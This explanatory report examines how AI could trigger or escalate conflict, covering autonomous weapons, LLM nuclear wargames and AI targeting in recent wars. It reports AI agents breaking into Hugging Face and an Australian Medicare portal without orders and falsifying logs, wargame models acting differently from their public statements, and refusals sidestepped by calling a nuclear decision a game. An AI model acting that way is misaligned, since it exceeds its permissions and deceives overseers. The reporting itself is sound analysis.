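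Some practices would help without any treaty. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already adds a notice to reports with machine-generated content. If the report on the Chinese ship had carried one, officials might have checked it before aircraft took off. Dumbacher also wants people on emergency conference calls to use only verified, unaltered data. He suggests that a future president might have to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence officers a fixed period to validate the evidence. The Arms Control Association proposes automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican in July 2026 warned of a rapid loss of human control over such decisions, but the laureates' appeal has no force unless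 governments take it up.

The most reliable protection against a false alarm is to wait. If a government retaliates only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, then a sensor fault, a faked video or a mistaken summary can't by itself cause a retaliatory launch. The United States can wait because its submarine-based missiles would survive an attack, and Dumbacher argues that it should therefore put accuracy before speed. Pakistan and North Korea would find this advice much harder to follow, since their land-based weapons might not survive a first strike.

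## Could autonomous weapons or AI agents start a clash that nobody ordered?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not cover conventional weapons, some of which already fire by themselves. Many warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because the crew would have only seconds to react.

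Automated weapons make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. Britain did not retaliate against its ally, but a rival that lost an aircraft this way might. The danger would be greater if the rival's weapons were automatic too, since they could return fire before either government knew what had happened.

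### Fighting at machine speed

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a report by American market regulators, a fund had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to the volume of trading. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

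In a military version, two navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. Suppose each boat answers a threat after ten seconds, with a response 10 per cent stronger than the threat. The nth response is then 1.1^n times as strong as the first move, so the 60th, after ten minutes, would be about 300 times as strong. If a human had to approve each response and took an hour, neither side would have responded in those ten minutes. If each response were instead 10 per cent weaker than the threat, the exchange would die out at either speed. The rule for responding causes the escalation, and speed matters because it leaves nobody time to change the rule.

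Each navy can test its own software thoroughly, but not against its rival's, which is secret. Two programs that work well separately may still behave badly together, as the trading programs did.

The comparison with trading fails in other ways. Nobody has the authority to stop both navies at once, as the futures exchange could stop all the traders. Sinkings also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most distorted trades afterwards. On the other hand, boats have to be within range and they run out of ammunition, so a real exchange of fire could not grow 300-fold. It would probably end as a small local battle, and humans would then decide whether to continue. Cyberattacks resemble trading more closely because programs can repeat them at almost no cost.

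A navy can also build a pause into its own weapons, for example by letting its boats shoot down missiles automatically but requiring a human order before the boats attack the ship that fired the missiles. This precaution is fairly easy to accept if the navy can tolerate losing a few boats, but much harder if the opponent's next salvo could sink the fleet.

### What one wargame found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports the results of a RAND wargame, an exercise in which people play commanders or governments in an invented conflict. RAND used the game to explore autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

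A commander who gives weapons more freedom to fire may look more determined, but also gives up some ability to hold back later. RAND's researchers add that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially attempts to calm a conflict. For example, a captain might recognise that an opponent who stops pursuing is offering a way out, but a program that measures only distance and speed could miss this.

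The game shows that this kind of escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is. RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated just as far with slower weapons. The machines in the game also don't exist yet, so their behaviour depends on what its designers assume about them. A fairer test would run many games and change only the speed of the weapons.

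*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a series of games with that kind of design, played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years of experience in national security. But the games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how fast the weapons were, so they do not test RAND's finding.

### Why losing a drone may cause less anger

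Experiments on drones give some reason to expect restraint. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg described wargames he ran with national security professionals. Groups faced similar crises, but the opponent shot down a drone in some and a crewed aircraft in others. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less, and a survey experiment supported the result.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost over $100 million. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The shootdown killed no one and caused less than $200 million in damage, so its direct harm rates HSL-1 on CARMA's scale.

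But the low stakes also make incidents more likely. A government may send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and its opponent may be readier to shoot at a machine. Whether drones make war more likely depends on which effect is larger:

| Patrols (invented numbers) | Incidents per decade | Chance that an incident leads to serious fighting | Expected serious clashes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
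| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |
| Drones, three times as many incidents | 30 | 1 in 200 | 0.15 |
| Drones, five times as many incidents | 50 | 1 in 200 | 0.25 |

In the table's example, each drone incident is a quarter as dangerous, so drones are safer only if they cause fewer than four times as many incidents. Nobody has measured drones' effects on both the number and the danger of incidents well enough to fill in the table with real numbers.

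Lin-Greenberg's results also apply to the side that loses a drone. If an autonomous boat killed 20 sailors, their government would have much the same reason to retaliate as if a human had fired. It might dismiss a claim of software failure as an excuse.

Restraint after losing a drone may also weaken deterrence. RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, although replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. A government's threat to respond to an attack is easier to believe when it has soldiers stationed on the ally's border, because the attack would put their lives at risk, whereas with drones it would risk only money.

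### When AI agents break in

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. In 2026 developers disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without anyone ordering them to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

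Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament:

- **19 June.** An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
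- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later.
- **15 September.** Government specialists confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident.
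- **19 September.** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it.

The direct harm seems to have been too small even for HSL-1. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

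The delay in disclosure is more worrying. OpenAI told the Australian government about the agent's intrusion 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

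### Accident or attack?

Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. If Chinese officials instead found an American company's agent inside a power grid's control system during a crisis over Taiwan, they would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or preparation for an attack.

Network traces might lead investigators to the company's computers but not to whoever gave the order, because a spy agency can rent or steal access to the same commercial model. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a Chinese-linked group used an AI coding tool for espionage. The intruder's actions are also evidence. Mapping a power station and preparing a way back in looks more like an attack than copying public-health tables and leaving. But investigators could still be misled, because a spy may try to look harmless and an AI agent that falsifies logs may be mistaken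 for a spy.

An example with invented numbers shows why an accident would be hard to recognise in a crisis. Suppose 80 per cent of unordered intrusions look harmless, compared with 10 per cent of those by states:

- In an ordinary month, investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that any intrusion is unordered. If it looks harmless, the chance rises to 47 per cent.
- In a crisis, they start at 1 per cent. The same evidence raises the chance to only about 7 per cent.

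The best evidence is probably in the developer's records, which can show what task someone gave the agent and what it did next. Suppose a developer could produce convincing records for 95 per cent of unordered intrusions, while a state could forge them for 5 per cent of the intrusions it ordered. Such records would raise the probability that the intrusion in the crisis was unordered from 7 per cent to about 61 per cent. A rival government might not trust an American company's records that much, especially if the US government had vetted them first.

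Once intrusions that nobody ordered are common, a state can also attack deliberately and blame a faulty AI agent. Accepting every such explanation invites more attacks, but a government that rejects them all may retaliate for an accident.

### What Australia did

Australia treated the intrusion as a fault in a company's product, not as a hostile act by the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained to OpenAI's chief executive and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected it. The government set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation.

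On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the findings. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a regulator that can test AI models and impose large penalties. The plans also include a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties.

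The recommendation on reporting is weaker than some headlines suggested. It is only that the government "consider" mandatory reports within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). However, Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to notify the government properly. Faster reports would reduce the time in which officials might blame the wrong culprit. But a reporting law can't help if the developer hasn't noticed the intrusion either, and OpenAI took almost two months to record this one.

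### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different terms for the technology. The Chinese statement uses "AI", and the American one uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI).

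The statements do not define "incident". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would count as an incident under Triolo's reading but probably not under Chan's.

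Triolo also points out that each government would first need a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. In the Australian case, a hotline would have been useless for the first 83 days unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner. After that, a quick warning with evidence could help, because an explanation is easier to believe if it arrives before the victim finds the intruder. A hotline would do little for two navies whose boats were already exchanging fire every ten seconds, though it might help their governments stop the fighting afterwards.

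By late November the channel was still more a plan than a working hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*), but neither government announced a major breakthrough.

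In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent reports one new understanding from Shenzhen, where both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both sides keep to it, the word "major" leaves out most of the incidents that could start an unordered clash. A patrol boat returning fire is probably too small to count as major, and the understanding doesn't cover a company's agent that strays into a foreign network, because that isn't a military operation.

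## What do language models do in simulated crises?

Even under an agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions, those humans could still ask a language model for advice. Language models are AI systems trained to predict and produce text, like those behind today's chatbots. Researchers test how they handle a crisis by having them play national leaders in an invented conflict. Most of the public debate concerns a February 2026 study that reported nuclear use in 95 per cent of its games.

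### Earlier simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models run countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 preset actions, from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear use, and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern.

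Such a result is hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts the same year, using a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. But experts are not always restrained. Some groups in Jacquelyn Schneider's war games on nuclear command networks launched nuclear attacks.

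In a 2025 benchmark from CSIS, language models played the roles of real states and made decisions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Findings about one model in one role may therefore reveal little about other models or roles.

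### How Payne's game works

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, wanted longer games in which players could build and exploit a reputation. He ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

The models lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta has a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each turn, a model picks one of 30 actions on an escalation ladder. Payne took the idea of the ladder from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models receive a description of each action but not its numerical value.

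| Part of the ladder | Actions | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signalling, a test explosion, a tactical strike on a military target |
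| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | A strike on a homeland base, threats to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

A turn has four steps:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It writes a public statement of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which can be different.
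4. The program reveals both actions at once. Territory shifts towards the side that escalated more, by an amount that depends on the gap between them.

A side wins outright once it is five points ahead on territory. Otherwise the game ends when one side surrenders, the turns run out, or both sides choose strategic nuclear war in the same turn.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chooses an action valued at 125 or more, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced is told that it was an accident.

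### What the 95 per cent refers to

In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21. Press accounts describe the main result differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to use.

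The paper adds to the confusion by calling tactical use "less common" than signalling, which is true if one counts each player in each game instead of counting games. Each model appears 14 times, including both sides of the game against itself, so there are 42 appearances in all. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Payne reports.

| Level reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Appearances in which a model reached it |
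|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 21 of 21 | 41 of 42 |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 20 of 21 | 32 of 42 |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 16 of 21 | 18 of 42 |
| All-out strategic war (1,000) | 3 of 21 | 3 of 42 |

Even the figure for tactical use may be a little too high, because it includes every action valued at 450 or more, and two of these, at 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three games in which a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the number of games with an actual nuclear strike would be 17. The figure also includes accidents, so some of the strikes may have started as a model's decision only to threaten one.

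### Where the games fall on the severity scale

The game doesn't record deaths, so placing its outcomes on CARMA's scale requires some assumptions. The table below sorts the games by the highest level either side reached.

| Highest level reached | Games | Level by deaths | Level by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling only | 1 | Depends on the conventional fighting | HSL-4, major-power conflict |
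| Tactical nuclear use | 4 | HSL-3 or HSL-4 for a few strikes on military targets | HSL-6, if any nuclear war between major nuclear powers counts |
| Threats to destroy cities | 13 | The same, if nobody carries out the threat | The same |
| All-out strategic war | 3 | HSL-5 or HSL-6 | HSL-6 |

Beta's 347 warheads would kill about 28 million people and Alpha's 1,944 about 160 million if each weapon directly killed 82,000 people, the average in the modelled war between the United States and Russia. Both figures are in HSL-5, and a famine could push the total into HSL-6.

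Seventeen games stopped at limited use or at threats, and three became all-out wars. Only one of the three was deliberate. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game in which each side believed the other was about to strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one and a campaign of tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. The accident rule raised both choices to all-out war (1,000).

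The post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make matters worse. The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Two of them caused all-out war, which ended the game before the models could explain or apologise. The objection is fair for all-out war. One deliberate all-out war in 21 games is also too few for a reliable rate. Even if the games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 24 per cent.

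### How the three models differed

The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical use | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached a strategic threat | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
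| Reached all-out war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident | 1 of 14, by choice |
| Actions that roughly matched the stated intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When it chose a nuclear test explosion (250 on the ladder) or anything higher, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. It often threatened to destroy cities but never attacked them. Gemini was unpredictable at every level.

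GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost to both of the other models. With one, it reached tactical nuclear use in all eight appearances and won six of them. Its opponents had often predicted its next move from its earlier restraint. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear campaign.

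A deadline changes the incentives in the game. Suppose a player is certain to lose by conventional means, but a nuclear strike on the last turn would give it an even chance of winning. Losing after a nuclear strike counts the same as any other loss, so the strike is the better choice. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason before one late strike, when it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". A real leader would face consequences after the deadline, and even a small chance of nuclear retaliation could outweigh the gain.

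Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Still, GPT-5.2's behavior changed enough to suggest that a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another.

### No concessions and no apologies

The models made about 650 choices, and none was a concession, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

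The models also never told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although their instructions prompted them to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A hotline like the one the United States and China are planning would not help models that behave this way, since neither side would use it to explain a mistake.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an action at any nuclear level, including signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own summary of the study, both give this figure for cases in which an enemy had used nuclear weapons. But the paper's figures for tactical use or above are lower, at 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in the appendix.

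### Did the scenarios cause the escalation?

The scenarios gave the models strong reasons not to back down. In one, three allies will reconsider their alliance if the leader looks weak. In another, whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins an entire mineral deposit. All three all-out wars came from the two scenarios that encourage nuclear use most strongly. In one of these, the leader is told that the enemy may be about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In the other, the leader is told that the regime could be destroyed and that "all options must be considered".

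The leaders' biographies may also have influenced the models' behaviour. Beta's leader is unpredictable, with a style the brief calls "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated those words when it explained its behaviour in that role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each.

The scenarios can't fully explain the escalation, because the models reacted so differently to the same one. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. It would be stronger evidence against this explanation if a model still escalated after its instructions had described a compromise as acceptable.

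### Did the rules cause it?

The scoring rewards escalation, since the side that escalates further gains territory. The menu of actions also affects how many games include a high-value action, because six of the 30 actions are valued at 450 or more and an average game contains about 31 choices by the two players. If both players chose at random, the chance of at least one such action would be 1 − 0.8^31, or over 99 per cent. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose these actions at most 11 per cent of the time, about half as often as a random player would. A rate of 9 per cent per choice would be enough to produce at least one in 95 per cent of games.

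The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that the models favour nuclear weapons. The lack of concessions is much harder to attribute to the list of available actions. Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, so a player choosing at random would make one about once every four turns.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States describe a game they ran about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own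 terms.

This suggests that the goal matters more than the weapons. But League and Dawson stress that they ran each version only a few times, and that they can't tell whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose testing all four combinations on a single model:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
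| **Players write their own moves** | Off-ramps in their first two versions | Nuclear use in their third version |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Not in either study | Payne's design |

They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would get 75, with a margin of error of at most about 11 percentage points. If models choosing their own goals escalated as often as models with set goals, that would be evidence against the idea that the rules cause the escalation.

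Running one model many times doesn't show whether a different model would behave the same way. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

### Do the models lack a sense of what is at stake?

Nobody is harmed when a model loses a simulated war, and models don't feel fear. Payne found little sense of horror in their reasoning, even though the instructions had reminded them how devastating nuclear war would be. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace goes further, suggesting that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* (2026) relays his comment, which he made to New Scientist.

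Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in the same wargame, even though the experts also knew that nobody would die. This suggests that the lack of real consequences doesn't fully explain the models' escalation. However, a lifetime of fear and memory may restrain people even when the war is imaginary. Payne's tournament can't settle the question because it had no human players.

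### Did the models learn it from strategists?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, blame the training data. They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats and miss most of the doubts.

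There is some evidence that models repeat what they have read. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests the idea another way. It asks nine models to decide the last round of a dispute over an invented resource, and changes only the language of the question. Its full title advises asking in Japanese. If the answers differ by language, the rules can't be the reason, because they are the same in every version. However, the test makes a nuclear strike unusually attractive, because only one side has nuclear weapons, launching them wins the game, and the other side can't retaliate.

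Training data alone would not explain why League and Dawson's players became violent only after Red received a goal. But both could contribute, since a goal might make a model look for ways to win, and the model might have learned those ways from strategic literature. If developers trained a model on many more examples of compromise and its behaviour in these games stayed the same, that would be evidence against the training-data explanation.

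Developers also train models on human ratings, which usually favor harmless answers. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 cautious, and that a deadline overcame the caution without removing it entirely, since GPT-5.2 still tried to limit its strikes. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming the training for escalation, which is nearly the reverse of his hypothesis.

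### What Payne and his critics conclude

Payne thinks the models have a kind of nuclear taboo, but a narrower one than humans have. Since 1945 governments have treated any use of nuclear weapons in war as forbidden. The models mostly treated a tactical strike as one more step in escalation and held back only from destroying cities. Payne acknowledges that the human record is short and that the taboo may have survived partly by luck. He also hopes simulations can help test theories of deterrence, if researchers first learn where models reason like people and where they don't.

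Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so they think a game without humans provides data about language models but very little about how a nuclear war would unfold. They would use the models to write scenarios, play an analyst or sort through notes after a game. League and Dawson agree that games without humans mostly show how models behave, but they think this is worth studying because teams of people and machines may make future decisions.

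Leo Keay tried to make the simulations more realistic. His article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, describes hundreds of runs of concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually began when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was in danger. Nuclear use mostly stayed limited, and the war tended to end in stalemate or bargaining.

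Keay gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how often nuclear weapons appeared in his games. Most of Payne's games also stopped short of all-out war, so Keay's results are closer to Payne's than the tone of the two articles suggests. Both sets of games suggest that a regional conventional war is where a model might consider a limited nuclear strike. On CARMA's scale, such a strike would move the conflict from HSL-3 or HSL-4 to a nuclear war whose final level nobody could predict.

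### A model that advises

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In his game, the program carries out a model's choice immediately, but a model used as an adviser can cause a strike only if a human accepts its recommendation. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use in one severe crisis in ten, and leaders follow that recommendation one time in 50. The advice would then cause a strike in one severe crisis in 500. If automation bias led leaders to follow it one time in ten, it would cause a strike in one in 100. Simulations in which models play alone cannot measure how often leaders would accept such recommendations.

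Advice can also do harm by leaving out options, as the Arms Control Association warns. The absence of concessions in Payne's games therefore seems more relevant to advising than the number of nuclear strikes. The effect of deadlines also seems more relevant, because leaders are most likely to want quick advice when time is short.

Refusals offer limited protection. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the researchers framed the same decision as a move in an academic game. An officer who asked for help with a "planning exercise" might therefore get a recommendation that the model would refuse to give if the officer described the situation as a real emergency.

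The LessWrong post suggests that AI could instead act as a check on human leaders, able to veto an escalation but never to start one. In Payne's simulations, only one of the three models, Gemini, chose to attack cities, and it did so only once, so such a veto might work against all-out war. It would probably be much less reliable against a first tactical strike, which the models themselves readily chose.

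Researchers could better test the effect of advice by giving the same simulated crisis to many teams of officials, letting half of them consult a model, and comparing the teams' decisions. They should record the options each team discussed as well as the one it chose, since a model might make teams less likely to consider a compromise without changing the number of nuclear strikes.

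## What do recent wars in which AI was used show?

In Payne's games, a language model's choice took effect at once. In real wars, AI has mostly helped people who then decide, by doing narrower jobs such as steering a drone, picking out a possible target or summarising reports. Four recent conflicts give some idea of what difference this makes. Russia's war on Ukraine is HSL-4 by deaths on CARMA's scale, and the other three rank as follows.

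| Conflict | Deaths | Level by deaths | Level by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | More than 70,000 by the Gaza health ministry's count, and about 1,200 in Israel on the first day | HSL-4 | HSL-3, regional conflict |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Roughly 70 to 80, by each government's count of its own dead | HSL-2 | HSL-3, limited warfare |
| Iran, from February 2026 | About 9,000 to 15,000, including Lebanon and Yemen | HSL-3 | HSL-4, if one major power is enough |

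### Ukraine

Both armies jam radio signals, and a drone usually misses if its pilot loses the video link. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that 10 to 20 per cent of manually flown drones hit their targets, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of those with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, ten hits require about 67 manually flown drones or 13 with autonomous navigation.

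A human still picks the target. Behind the front line, software from the American company Palantir combines satellite images, drone footage and reports to propose targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he was describing his own company's product.

AI did not start this war, and its effect on the war's growth is hard to judge. Cheaper hits let both armies kill more people for the same money. They also make it dangerous to gather troops for an attack, which may be one reason the front has moved slowly.

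The most worrying use of AI came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service used 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack airfields that housed long-range bombers, part of Russia's nuclear forces. The service said that humans flew the drones remotely, but that some lost their signal and completed the mission using AI. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while unnamed American officials told Reuters that it hit about 20. Russia responded with large missile and drone attacks, but not with nuclear weapons.

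India's strikes on Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles, a few weeks earlier, also ended without nuclear use. Two cases without nuclear retaliation are only mildly reassuring, because the true chance of retaliation could still be as high as 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Wars can also spread when outsiders learn to fight in them. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train on drones. But drone attacks by Mexican cartels had risen from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before those reports appeared. So far, in their view, human skill has spread rather than AI.

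### Gaza

The main account of how Israel used AI comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They also said that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

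If the officers' figures are right, checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each took about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour per name, it would have taken 18 people a year. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Humans approved the strikes, but 20 seconds is too short to find most such mistakes.

Israel also attacked targets much faster than in earlier wars. By the military's figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 Gaza war, it attacked 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days, or about 110 a day. Another program, The Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a machine had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, when people had previously found about 50 a year.

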